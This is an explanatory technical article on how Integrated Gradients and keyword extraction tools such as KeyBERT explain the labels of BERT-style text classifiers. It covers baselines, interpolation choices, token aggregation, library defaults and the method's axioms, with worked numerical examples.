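# Integrated Gradients and keyword extraction as explanations of transformer text classifiers

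## What a token-level explanation of a classifier is

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text one label from a fixed set. For example, it might label a film review "positive" or "negative", or a forum post "toxic" or "acceptable". Many current classifiers are transformers, a type of neural network that first learns general patterns of language from a large body of text. Developers then train the network further on texts that people have labelled, a step called fine-tuning. The fine-tuned classifier outputs a label and a probability, but no reason for either.

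A token-level explanation is an attempt to give the missing reason for a classifier's label by identifying parts of the text. A token is the unit a transformer works with, either a whole word or a piece of one. Some methods give every token a number, called an attribution, for its share in the output, while others pick out a few words. Software usually displays the result as coloured highlighting. Two common methods are Integrated Gradients, which uses the classifier's own derivatives, and keyword extraction with tools such as KeyBERT, which finds the words closest in meaning to the whole text. Both make it easy to produce highlights, but it is much harder to know whether the highlighted words led the classifier to choose the label. Following one text through a classifier helps show why.

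### From a review to a label

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the design that many of these classifiers follow. *Behind the pipeline*, by Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models and the software to run them, gives a worked example with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. In the example, a DistilBERT classifier fine-tuned on sentences from film reviews labels the text "I hate this so much!"

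A tokenizer first splits the text and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. (BERT's vocabulary has 30,000 entries.) The review comes out like this:

| Token | [CLS] | i | hate | this | so | much | ! | [SEP] | [PAD], eight times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 101 | 1045 | 5223 | 2023 | 2061 | 2172 | 999 | 102 | 0 |

Every word here is common enough to have its own vocabulary entry. For a word without one, the tokenizer takes the longest opening piece in the vocabulary, then does the same with the remainder, marking each later piece with two hash signs. In the small demonstration vocabulary of Hugging Face's *WordPiece tokenization*, "hugs" becomes "hug" and "##s". If the tokenizer reaches a point where no piece fits, it replaces the whole word with a single unknown token, so the classifier never receives the original word. When a word is split,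 an explanation scores each piece separately, and someone has to decide how to combine those scores into one for the word.

The tokens in square brackets are not part of the review. [CLS] opens every input, and the classifier bases its prediction on that position. [SEP] closes the input and also separates the two texts when a task involves a pair. [PAD] fills out shorter inputs. The model processed this review together with a 16-token sentence, so the tokenizer added eight [PAD] tokens to make the lengths equal, and the model's attention mechanism ignores them. [MASK] is used in BERT's first round of training, in which Devlin and colleagues selected 15% of the tokens at random, replaced most of those with [MASK], and trained the network to predict the originals. It does not occur during fine-tuning, a mismatch that Devlin and colleagues point out. Explanation methods often need a blank text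 for comparison, and [PAD] and [MASK] are natural choices for building one.

Next, the model looks up an embedding for each token, which in the standard-sized BERT is a list of 768 numbers. BERT adds a second embedding for the token's position and a third for which of two texts the token belongs to. The sums then pass through a series of layers, 12 in this size of BERT. Each layer updates the vector at every position using information from the other positions, so after a few layers the vector for "hate" also contains information about "so much". This mixing is one reason explanation methods usually trace the output back to the embeddings, where each vector still belongs to one token.

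A classification layer at the top of the model multiplies the final [CLS] vector by a small matrix with one row per label. This gives the model's raw scores, called logits, which are 4.17 for "negative" and −3.35 for "positive". The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The probabilities are 0.9995 for "negative" and 0.0005 for "positive", so the label is "negative".

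### The gradient as a first guess

If one of the 768 numbers in the embedding of "hate" increases by a tiny amount and everything else stays fixed, the "negative" logit changes slightly. The change in the logit divided by the change in that number is the partial derivative of the logit with respect to that number. The gradient is the list of these partial derivatives for all the input numbers. The review has eight tokens, excluding padding, so its gradient has 8 × 768 = 6,144 entries. A single backward pass through the network, as used in training, computes them all.

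The case for treating these numbers as importance comes from image recognition. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, began with a linear model, whose score for a class is

$$S(x) = w^\top x + b.$$

In a linear model, the size of each weight in $w$ measures how much the corresponding input counts, and $w$ is the gradient of $S$. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it close to any input $x_0$, and the weights of that function are the gradient at $x_0$. Simonyan and colleagues therefore ranked the pixels of an image by the size of their derivatives, reasoning that a small change affects the score most at pixels with large derivatives.

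They differentiated the raw class score, or logit, rather than the probability, and the choice matters when the classifier is confident. At 0.9995, as in the review above, the probability can barely rise further, and its derivatives are about 0.0005 times those of the gap between the two logits.

Li, Chen and colleagues applied the method to text in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (2015), using recurrent networks, an older design that processes words one after another. In "I hate the movie", all three of their sentiment models had their largest derivatives at "hate". Each word is represented by a vector of numbers, called an embedding, and each number has its own derivative, but a reader wants one score per word. One option is to take the overall size of the word's derivatives, but this discards the sign, so the reader can't tell whether the word raised or lowered the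 classifier's score. Another option, which *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (2021) adopts, is "gradient times input", which keeps a sign by multiplying each number in the embedding by its derivative and adding up the products.

Li and colleagues also found a sentence on which the method failed. Their simplest network correctly labeled "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting" very negative, but the derivatives were large only in the second clause, so the method assigned no importance to "I hate the movie". When they ran "though the plot is interesting" through the network alone, the network classified it as positive with high confidence. The network must therefore have relied on the opening clause to label the full sentence negative.

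A derivative describes a classifier's behaviour only very close to the input. It gives the effect of slightly changing the embedding of "hate", which can differ greatly from the effect of removing the word. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, note that an input can matter even when its gradient is zero. To address this weakness, Integrated Gradients averages gradients over a series of intermediate inputs between a neutral baseline and the real text.

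### Two different questions about the same text

An attribution method measures which parts of the input influenced one model's output. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (Kancharla, 2026) applies Integrated Gradients to a DistilBERT sentiment classifier, and in one positive review "wonderful" and "engaging" received high scores. Another classifier could give the words in that review quite different scores, because the scores depend on the classifier's weights.

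Keyword extraction selects words that represent what a text is about. In an example from KeyBERT's documentation, the text is a paragraph that defines supervised learning, and the top single words are "learning" (0.46), "algorithm" (0.46), "training" (0.45), "class" (0.41) and "mapping" (0.37). Each score is the cosine similarity between the word's embedding and the paragraph's embedding, which measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. The calculation doesn't involve a classifier, so the five keywords would be the same for a topic classifier, a spam filter and a detector of machine-written text, even though the three would give the paragraph unrelated labels.

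The two kinds of answer may still overlap. A topic classifier presumably relies on topical words, which KeyBERT tends to find. There is less reason to expect overlap for a sentiment classifier, because a film review can contain the same topical words whether or not the reviewer liked the film.

Later comparisons involve three other sources of token scores. LIME changes or masks words in many copies of the text, records the classifier's outputs, and fits a simple linear model whose weights become the scores. SHAP divides the output among the tokens using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. Attention weights are the proportions in which a transformer layer mixes information from different positions. Some researchers interpret them directly as importance, but studies of whether this is justified have reached conflicting conclusions.

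### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished two qualities that earlier work had often conflated, though an explanation can have either without the other. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction, and plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation.

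They illustrate the gap with an invented system that highlights words in the input. It highlights random content words when the classifier's output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users will do better at their task with this system because they trust outputs with sensible-looking highlights, which are the correct ones. But the highlights are unrelated to how the classifier reached its output, so even the plausible ones are entirely unfaithful. A study that measured only how well users did would still rate the system a success.

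They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation shows how the model reached that prediction. An explanation that is convincing but unfaithful may be the worst combination, because a clumsy one would at least have made the judge cautious.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from this that a test of faithfulness must not rely on human judgement of an explanation's quality. People cannot see whether a highlight matches the model's workings, and they would not need the highlight if they could. Comparing the highlight with words that annotators marked as the right reasons does not test faithfulness either, because it measures what the model should have used. Suppose a classifier has learned a shortcut, a simple cue that predicts the label in the training data but should not decide it, such as a star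 rating left in the text of a review. A faithful highlight would fall on the star rating and look wrong to nearly everyone, but it would be very useful because it would reveal the shortcut.

Recent work still confuses faithfulness with plausibility. Kancharla lists faithfulness among the criteria for comparing methods but assesses it by eye, as the degree to which highlighted tokens "plausibly influence" the prediction. Integrated Gradients comes out ahead largely because it picks adjectives and negations. Those words probably do matter in a sentiment model, but the comparison is still evidence about plausibility. *Learning to Explain* (2026) goes further and trains a small network to convert BERT's attention patterns into token scores that agree with human rationales. When BERT relies on something no annotator would mark, this training pushes the scores away from it.

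Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Any explanation short enough to be useful leaves something out, so one can always find an input on which it fails. Jacovi and Goldberg consider the search for a strictly faithful method hopeless and prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input. Token scores can only be so faithful because they presuppose that the parts of a text contribute independently. In "not good", for example, the negative meaning comes from the two words together, which separate scores for "not" and "good" can't fully capture.

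### Who uses these explanations

Developers use token scores to find out why a classifier got a text wrong, or whether it got others right for a bad reason. Auditors use them to check whether a classifier relies on information it should ignore. The Alan Turing Institute's *Feature Attribution with Integrated Gradients in NLP* describes typical cases: clinicians checking that a risk score rests on relevant symptoms in a doctor's notes, a fairness audit of loan applications, and a moderation team tracing false alarms. These are illustrations, not reports of deployed systems, but some research projects have similar aims. *MUTEX* (2026) highlights toxic passages in Urdu for content moderators. *From Arraignment to Resolution* (2026) applies Integrated Gradients to a model of court cases to support oversight, though it scores whole blocks of input, such as the clerks' notes, instead of single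 tokens.

All of these uses depend on faithfulness, but exploring a corpus does not. A researcher who wants to know what each of ten thousand documents is about can run KeyBERT without training a classifier. The keywords are a problem only when someone presents them as the reason for a label.

Fine-tuned encoders, the BERT-type models that turn a whole text into vectors and do not generate text, are still useful in late 2026 because they cost little and their weights are accessible. Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, tried to replace the predictors of published papers with Jev, a commercial model that answers classification questions without any training on the task. Jev matched or beat each paper's own method on 12 of 46 test sets, but on only 4 of the 38 where that method had been trained on the paper's labels. Fine-tuning remained the most accurate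 option, although the best results from 500 labels came from a fine-tuned open language model much larger than BERT. Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, found encoders competitive with prompted GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both since superseded, at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost or less. An organisation can also run an encoder on its own machines with access to the weights, which are needed to compute gradients.

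## How Integrated Gradients scores the tokens of a text

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced Integrated Gradients to deal with inputs that matter even though their gradient is zero. They illustrated the problem with a network that has a single input:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x).$$

ReLU is a standard component of neural networks that returns its input when the input is positive and 0 otherwise. The function $f$ therefore rises linearly from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$, then stays at 1. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output rises from 0 to 1. Only $x$ changed, so $x$ must account for the whole rise. Yet the gradient at $x = 2$ is 0, so gradient times input is also 0.

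This is saturation, and it also affects the probabilities of confident classifiers, such as the 0.9995 for "I hate this so much!"

Integrated Gradients averages the slope along the path from the baseline to the input, then multiplies that average by the distance between them. Between 0 and 2, the slope of $f$ is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so it averages ½. Multiplying by the distance, 2, gives 1, which equals the rise in the output. When Potts (2022) ran this example in a notebook for a Stanford course, gradient times input returned 0 and Integrated Gradients returned 1.

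### The integral and the sum that replaces it

For a model with many inputs, the attribution of input number $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

Here $F$ is the output to explain, $x$ is the list of input numbers and $x'$ is the baseline. The expression $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ is the point a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the straight line from baseline to input, so at $\alpha = 0.5$ every number is halfway between its two values. The term inside the integral is the partial derivative of the output with respect to input $i$ at that point, and the integral averages it over the path. The factor in front is the change in input $i$ from the baseline to the text. If an input has the same value in both, this factor is 0 and so is the attribution, however large the derivatives are.

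Over a very short stretch of the path, the change in the output equals each input's derivative times its small movement, summed over the inputs. Adding up these changes along the whole path gives the total change in the output, so the attributions sum to $F(x) - F(x')$. This property is called completeness, and it is one of several that Sundararajan and colleagues use to justify the method.

Nobody can solve the integral exactly for a transformer, so software evaluates the gradient at $m$ points and takes the average:

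$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral. They advise developers to check that the attributions add up to roughly the right total and use more steps if they don't. In the saturation example, the points for five steps are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. Two of the five slopes are 1, so the attribution is 0.8 instead of 1. With 25 steps, it is 0.96.

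Several tools default to Gauss–Legendre quadrature, which uses unevenly spaced points with unequal weights. With $m$ points, the sum is exact for polynomials up to degree $2m - 1$. For smooth functions, this method typically needs fewer points than an even grid for the same accuracy.

The evenly spaced version takes about ten lines of code, and Potts includes an implementation for teaching. The code mistakenly adds $k/m$ to the baseline before multiplying by $(x - x')$, which is harmless only because the notebook uses a zero baseline.

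### "Not good" worked by hand

A model with two inputs is small enough to do on paper. Let $n$ be 1 if a text contains "not" and 0 if it doesn't, let $g$ do the same for "good", and let the sentiment score be

$$F(n, g) = g - 2ng.$$

An empty text scores 0, "good" alone scores 1, "not" alone scores 0, and "not good" scores −1. The partial derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial n} = -2g, \qquad \frac{\partial F}{\partial g} = 1 - 2n.$$

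The text is "not good", or (1, 1), and the baseline is the empty text, (0, 0). On the straight line between them both inputs equal $\alpha$, so

$$\mathrm{IG}_{\text{not}} = \int_0^1 -2\alpha\,d\alpha = -1, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_{\text{good}} = \int_0^1 (1 - 2\alpha)\,d\alpha = 0.$$

The two attributions add up to −1, which equals $F(1,1) - F(0,0)$, as completeness requires. Gradient times input uses only the slopes at (1, 1) and gives −2 to "not" and −1 to "good", for a total of −3, three times the actual change in $F$.

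The word "good" matters to this model even though its attribution is 0, since deleting it from the text would move the model's score from −1 to 0. Its attribution is 0 because its derivative is positive on the first half of the path, where there is little "not", and negative by the same amount on the second half. A token can therefore be left uncoloured in a highlighted text because two effects cancelled. The attributions also depend on the baseline, and starting from something other than the empty text can change them for both words.

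The evenly spaced sum adds a small error. With 20 steps, it gives −1.05 to "not" and −0.05 to "good", a total 10% too large. With 50 steps, the scores are −1.02 and −0.02, so "good" still gets a slightly negative score although its true attribution is 0. Using the midpoint of each step instead of the end would make both scores exact here, because the derivatives change linearly.

Sundararajan and colleagues also applied the method to a convolutional network, an older and simpler design than a transformer, which they trained to predict what sort of answer a question calls for. As expected, "how many" received high scores when the network predicted a number. The method also identified the name "charles" as a trigger for a yes/no answer in "did charles oakley play more minutes than robert parish ?" This looks like a shortcut, but they did not test whether changing the name changed the prediction.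 In a translation system, the English "morning" accounted for most of the score of the German "morgen".

### Which vectors to interpolate

The formula needs points between the baseline and the text, but there are no usable points between token numbers. In BERT's vocabulary, "hate" is 5223 and [PAD] is 0. The halfway point, 2611.5, is not a token, and the whole numbers near it belong to unrelated words. *IMDB TorchText Interpret*, a tutorial for the widely used explanation library Captum, therefore interpolates embeddings. This can be done at several places in a transformer.

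BERT's embedding block adds each token's three embeddings and then applies layer normalisation, which rescales the token's vector to a standard mean and spread. Integrated Gradients can interpolate the word embeddings alone, the sum before normalisation, or the block's output.

Integrated Gradients gives the same scores whether it interpolates the word embeddings or their sum with the position vectors, as long as the baseline keeps the positions of the real text. The position vectors then cancel in $x - x'$, and the gradient with respect to the sum equals the gradient with respect to the word embeddings. If the baseline sets the whole sum to zero, part of each token's score reflects its position.

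Because of layer normalisation, the choice between interpolating the word embeddings and interpolating the embedding block's output can affect the token scores. Interpolated word embeddings still pass through the normalisation and come out with the standard spread, while vectors interpolated at the block's output skip that step. The midpoint of two normalised vectors at right angles, for example, has about 71% of their spread, so the layers above receive smaller vectors than the block would normally produce. The endpoints and the total that completeness requires are the same either way. Only the division of that total among the tokens can change, so checking the total won't reveal which version someone used.

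Captum's *Interpreting BERT Models (Part 1)* shows how much the choice can matter. The tutorial uses a BERT model that answers questions by marking where the answer starts and ends in a passage. The question is "What is important to us?", and the answer starts at the second "to" in "It is important to us to include, empower and support humans of all kinds." The tutorial scores the word embeddings and the position embeddings separately. The five top tokens for the start of the answer are:

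| Word embeddings | "it" | "," | "important" | "to" | "us" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position embeddings | "##power" | "it" | "humans" | "us" | "to" |

The two lists share only "it" and "to", because the "us" in the top row comes from the question and the other "us" comes from the passage. According to the tutorial's commentary, the word embeddings give high scores to "em", "##power", "what" and "?", but none of these is in the top five, probably because the commentary was written for an earlier run.

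One can also interpolate at a higher layer of the network, but each vector there contains information from the whole text. Seldon's *Integrated gradients for transformers models*, a worked example for the company's Alibi library, therefore favors the embedding block. An older version, Alibi's *integrated gradients transformers*, used a transformer block, with only 5 steps. Mersha and Kalita (2026), in *Explainable AI*, apply the method layer by layer to follow how relevance shifts through the network.

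### Tokens that stay fixed

Most recipes build the baseline by replacing every ordinary token with [PAD] and leaving [CLS] and [SEP] where they are. Since those two tokens are the same at both ends of the path, they score exactly 0 whether or not the model uses them.

The attention mask, which marks the positions the model should ignore, is the same for the baseline as for the real text, so the model attends to every [PAD] token in the baseline.

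Seldon's recipe fixes all special tokens, including [UNK], the unknown token, so they always score 0, even when [UNK] replaces an important word. One of the film reviews in its example contains the words "his performance was quite [UNK]", where the missing word may well be the reviewer's verdict.

A tutorial for TextAttack, a library for testing language models with altered inputs, instead sets every token ID in the baseline to 0, including those of [CLS] and [SEP]. These two markers then receive part of the total attribution, and the total changes because the baseline is a different input.

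### Logit or probability

Integrated Gradients explains one number, so the user has to choose which output of the model to explain. Sundararajan and colleagues define $F$ as an output between 0 and 1, which for a classifier means a probability. Seldon's example also uses probabilities, while Potts uses logits. The *Integrated Gradients* page in the documentation of Xplique, another library, recommends the layer before the softmax.

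The choice between explaining the probability and explaining the logit affects which part of the path counts most. With two labels, let $p$ be the probability of the predicted label and $d$ its logit minus the other one. A small change in $d$ changes the probability by $p(1-p)$ times as much. That factor is 0.25 when the classifier is undecided and 0.0005 for the review "I hate this so much!" Scores for the probability therefore come mostly from the stretch of the path where the classifier is undecided, which may be short enough for a coarse set of steps to miss. Scores for the predicted label's logit have no such weighting, but they miss the effect of a word that makes "negative" more probable only by lowering the "positive" logit. Explaining $d$ avoids both problems.

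The user also chooses which label to explain. The sign of a score is relative to that label, so when Seldon's example explains a "negative" prediction, "dislike" gets a positive score and "love" a negative one. Potts's transformer code explains a text's correct label, whereas other tools explain the label the model predicted. These labels differ when the model misclassifies a text, so someone investigating an error needs to know which one the scores explain. If there are only two possible labels and the target is the probability, switching from one label to the other reverses the signs of the scores.

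### From 768 numbers to one coloured word

The formula produces one attribution for each of the 768 numbers in a token's embedding. Seldon adds these attributions with their signs, which gives one score per token and preserves completeness. Adding their absolute values, or taking the length of the attribution vector, discards the sign.

These rules can rank the same tokens differently. Suppose one token has attributions of +3 and −2, and another has +1 and +1. The second token ranks higher by signed sum (2 versus 1), but the first ranks higher by absolute sum (5 versus 2) and by length (about 3.6 versus 1.4).

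Fan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Prediction of Renal Tumor Malignancy From Radiology Reports*, used absolute sums. Their model uses scan reports and health records to predict whether a kidney tumour is malignant, and they computed Integrated Gradients at its word-embedding layer. "Greater", "irregularly" and "huge" scored highest, which they interpreted as a strong association with malignancy. Absolute sums can't support that interpretation, though it is medically sensible, because a word that made malignancy less likely would score just as high. They also dropped every token of one or two characters as trivial, including "no", which is not trivial in a radiology report.

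Words that the tokenizer split need another rule. Summing the pieces keeps the total intact. Fan and colleagues average them, which lowers the score of a long word if only one of its pieces matters. An example in the documentation of Transformers Interpret, a package that explains transformers in two lines of code, shows how far apart the rules can be. A model scores how well a passage answers "How many people live in Berlin?", and the passage gives the figure as 3,520,031. The tokenizer turns that number into six tokens:

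| Token | 3 | , | 520 | , | 03 | ##1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.048 | 0.040 | 0.163 | −0.006 | 0.019 | −0.024 |

The scores of the number's six tokens sum to 0.240, which would make the number the second most important item in the passage, after "population" (0.357) and ahead of "inhabitants" (0.239). Their average is 0.040, which would put it eighth, behind "of", "a" and "in". A rule that joins only the pieces marked with hash signs would still leave the number in five parts. The package lists all six tokens separately, so a reader skimming the highlights could easily miss that the answer to the question had much effect.

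Many tools then rescale the scores for display. Captum's BERT tutorial divides them by their Euclidean norm, so that their squares add up to 1. This preserves the scores' order and sign but makes texts hard to compare, because a text that barely changed the classifier's output gets highlights as bright as one that changed it a lot.

### Reading the convergence gap

The convergence gap is the sum of the computed attributions minus $F(x) - F(x')$. In the "not good" model with 20 steps, the gap is −1.10 − (−1) = −0.10. Captum's *Integrated Gradients* page calls it the convergence delta, and the library can return it for each text.

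The gap has to be judged relative to the total rise in probability: 0.02 is negligible if the probability rose by 0.9 and serious if it rose by 0.05. One also has to compute the gap before rescaling the scores or taking their absolute values. For "I love you, I like you", the scores that Transformers Interpret prints add up to 2.08, although a probability can't rise by more than 1. Their squares add up to 1, so the package has evidently rescaled them, and a user can't check completeness from the printed numbers.

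A large gap means that the sum approximates the integral poorly, and the usual remedy is to use more steps. A small gap does not guarantee that the token scores are accurate, because overestimates for some tokens can cancel underestimates for others. The gap also does not measure faithfulness, since it would be 0 for a perfectly computed integral even if the baseline were badly chosen.

### What common tools do by default

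Captum works with PyTorch, a framework for building neural networks. By default, it uses 50 steps and Gauss–Legendre quadrature and doesn't return the convergence gap. For a classifier, the user must name the label to explain. Seldon's *alibi.explainers.integrated_gradients* lists the same step and quadrature defaults for Alibi, which also requires a label. Xplique also uses 50 steps, PnPXAI's *IntegratedGradients* page gives 20, and TextAttack's tutorial sets 10.

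The default baseline in Captum, Alibi, Xplique and PnPXAI is zero, which can mean quite different inputs for text. If a Captum user computes the embeddings first and passes them in, the baseline is a vector of zeros, as Sundararajan and colleagues recommend for text. Captum also has a version that interpolates at a layer inside the model and takes token numbers as input. Captum's source code shows that this version fills in token number 0 and runs it through the layer. In BERT's vocabulary, number 0 is [PAD]. In XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT, padding is number 1, as a printout in the GitHub notebook *interpret flair* shows. Number 0 there is the marker that opens a text, so the same line of code compares a review with a row of opening markers. Captum's *Utilities* page, however, describes number 0 as commonly the unknown token.

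Transformers Interpret makes more of the decisions for the user. *A Practical guide on Explainable AI Techniques* (Bennetot, Donadello and colleagues, 2021) describes it as running on top of Captum and using Integrated Gradients by default. It explains the predicted label and gives [CLS] and [SEP] a score of 0. Its documentation describes the scores for the other label of a two-label classifier as the inverse, which is exactly true of probabilities but not of logits in general. In early 2026, Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source projects, listed no code updates for more than two years, so the library may not work with newer models.

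Four published recipes, all with 50 steps, show the variety among people who would each say they used Integrated Gradients:

| Recipe | What it interpolates | Baseline | Output explained | Score per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captum's BERT tutorial | Output of embedding block | [PAD], with [CLS] and [SEP] kept | Logit | Signed sum, rescaled |
| Seldon | Output of embedding block | [PAD], with all special tokens kept | Probability | Signed sum |
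| Potts | Output of embedding block | Padding, with opening and closing tokens kept | Logit | Signed sum minus the text's mean, rescaled |
| Fan and colleagues | Word embeddings | Not stated | Probability | Absolute sum |

Subtracting the mean, as Potts does, sounds like a detail of presentation, but it can reverse the sign of a score. Suppose two people use the same DistilBERT sentiment model to explain why "I love you, I like you" is positive. One uses Transformers Interpret. The other takes the same attributions and applies Potts's rule before colouring the words:

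| Token | [CLS] | i | love | you | , | i | like | you | [SEP] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As printed | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.78 | 0.39 | −0.02 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| After subtracting the mean | −0.23 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.15 | −0.25 | −0.11 | −0.04 | 0.11 | −0.23 |

Both people use the same model, baseline and integral, but the first sees "like" count in favour of "positive", while the second sees it count slightly against. The second also sees the two special tokens, which the recipe had fixed at 0, among the strongest negative evidence. If the two had also chosen different layers, targets or baselines, even "love" might not have scored highest in both versions.

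### The cost in gradient calls

Integrated Gradients takes one forward and one backward pass per step, so 50 steps take about 50 times as much computation as a plain gradient. Checking the convergence gap adds two forward passes. Each additional label needs its own set of gradients, so explaining all seven labels of the emotion classifier in a Transformers Interpret example at 50 steps takes 350 gradient calls for one text. Sundararajan and colleagues needed 100 to 1,000 steps for their translation system, which they attributed to the network being highly nonlinear.

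Captum processes all the intermediate inputs as a single batch unless the user splits it, so one text takes up as much memory as 50 texts. A user in the PyTorch forum thread *Gradient memory Issue* ran out of memory this way on a 16-gigabyte graphics card. Splitting the batch solves the problem, but the card still computes the same number of gradients and does less of the work in parallel.

A user of Transformers Interpret reported on GitHub that Integrated Gradients took 2.6 seconds per text for a small DeBERTa model, another relative of BERT, on an Nvidia T4 graphics card. The user ran 30 steps, one at a time because larger batches had caused memory errors. At that speed, 10,000 texts would take a little over seven hours. Running every text with 20 steps first, then rerunning with more steps only those whose convergence gap exceeds 5% of the total, can save time.

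## What the theorems about Integrated Gradients guarantee

Sundararajan and colleagues wrote down axioms, which are properties that a sensible attribution method should have, and looked for a method that satisfies all of them. They took this approach because they could think of no experiment that separated errors of the attribution method from odd behavior by the classifier. For example, if deleting the top-scored pixels of an image barely changes the classifier's output, the method may have picked the wrong pixels, or the classifier may behave oddly because an image with holes in it is unlike anything in its training data.

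### The axioms

| Axiom | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (a) | If the text and the baseline differ in one input and the outputs differ, that input gets a non-zero score | Adding "hate" to a blank text changes the output, so "hate" can't score 0 |
| Sensitivity (b), or dummy | An input that never affects the output scores 0 | If a model uses only the first ten tokens, the eleventh scores 0 |
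| Implementation invariance | Two models with the same output for every input get the same scores | One network computes $2x$ and another computes $x + x$ |
| Linearity | The scores for a weighted sum of two models are the weighted sum of their scores | If a system averages two classifiers' logits, each token's score is the average of its two scores |
| Completeness | The scores add up to the output at the text minus the output at the baseline | If the probability rises from 0.50 to 0.95, the scores total 0.45 |
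| Symmetry | Two interchangeable inputs score the same if they have equal values in the text and equal values in the baseline | In a model of $x_1 + x_2$ where both inputs go from 0 to 1, both get the same score |

Sensitivity (a) rules out the plain gradient, which gives 0 to an input that has saturated the output. Implementation invariance rules out DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which both pass scores backwards through the network one layer at a time, using differences from a baseline instead of derivatives. Because of the chain rule, multiplying derivatives through the layers gives the same result however the network is built. The chain rule doesn't generally hold for differences, so two networks that compute the same function can get different scores.

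Implementation invariance does not guarantee that two models with the same output on every text get the same attributions. The axiom requires the models to agree on every input, and the inputs here are embeddings, including the points between them that correspond to no text. For example, replacing the "not good" model, $g - 2ng$, with $g - 2n^2g$ doesn't change the output for any real text, because $n$ is always 0 or 1 and $n^2$ equals $n$. But the two models differ at the intermediate points, so the Integrated Gradients attribution changes from −1 to −4/3 for "not" and from 0 to +1/3 for "good".

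### Why the scores add up

Completeness follows from the chain rule and the fundamental theorem of calculus. If $\gamma(\alpha)$ stands for the point $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ on the path, the output changes along the path at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}F(\gamma(\alpha)) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial x_i}.$$

Integrating from 0 to 1 turns the left side into the total change, $F(x) - F(x')$, and each term on the right into the Integrated Gradients score of one input.

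Sensitivity (a) follows because, if the text and the baseline differ in only one input, all the others score 0 and the one that differs receives the whole change in the output.

Sundararajan and colleagues assumed a continuous function with derivatives almost everywhere, but Lerma and Lucas (2021) pointed out in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* that this is too weak for the fundamental theorem of calculus to hold. Their counterexample is Cantor's staircase, a continuous function that rises from 0 to 1 although its slope is 0 almost everywhere. Integrating the slope gives 0, so the scores would add up to 0 instead of 1.

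Lerma and Lucas proved completeness under stricter conditions. The change in the output must be at most some fixed multiple of the change in the input, and the output must have derivatives at almost every point of the path itself. The function $\max(x_1, x_2)$ fails the second condition between (0, 0) and (1, 1) because the straight line between them runs along the function's kink, so Integrated Gradients is undefined there. A real network is unlikely to fail in this way, since the path would have to run along a kink by coincidence, and BERT's layers use a smooth function in place of ReLU.

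### Paths and shared costs

Nothing in the derivation requires a straight line. Any smooth path $\gamma$ from the baseline to the text gives a set of scores,

$$A_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\gamma(t))}{\partial x_i}\,\gamma_i'(t)\,dt,$$

and these add up to the same total. Sundararajan and colleagues call such methods path methods.

Lerma and Lucas illustrate how much the path matters with the function $x_1x_2$ and a path from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The score of $x_1$ is the area under the path, and the score of $x_2$ is the area above it. The two areas fill a square of area 1, so the scores always add up to 1, but a path can divide that total in any proportion. In the "not good" model, "good" scores +1 if the path brings it in before "not" and −1 if the path brings it in after.

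Economists had already studied this problem as how to divide a joint project's cost among its participants. In the method of Aumann and Shapley, published in 1974, everyone's demand grows in proportion from zero to its final level. Each participant pays its final demand multiplied by the average marginal cost of that demand along the way. Integrated Gradients is the same method, with the model's output as the cost and the inputs as the demands.

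Sundararajan and colleagues used a theorem from this literature that Friedman published in 2004. They took it to show that path methods are the only methods that satisfy implementation invariance, sensitivity (b), linearity and completeness. They also argued that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry, which would make Integrated Gradients the only symmetric path method.

Even as stated, the claim covered only methods that use a single path. The Shapley–Shubik method, on which SHAP is based, averages over many paths, one for each order in which the inputs can be switched one at a time from their baseline values to their real ones. It satisfies all the same axioms as Integrated Gradients but can give different scores.

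Sundararajan and colleagues compare Integrated Gradients with Shapley–Shubik on $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Along the straight line between them, the inputs are $(\alpha, 3\alpha)$, so $x_1$ is always the smaller and the output rises only with $x_1$. Integrated Gradients therefore gives 1 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$. Shapley–Shubik switches the inputs from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time, and averages the resulting changes in output over both orders. In either order, the first switch leaves the output at 0, because the other input is still 0, and the second raises it to 1. Each input is switched second in one of the two orders, so each gets ½.

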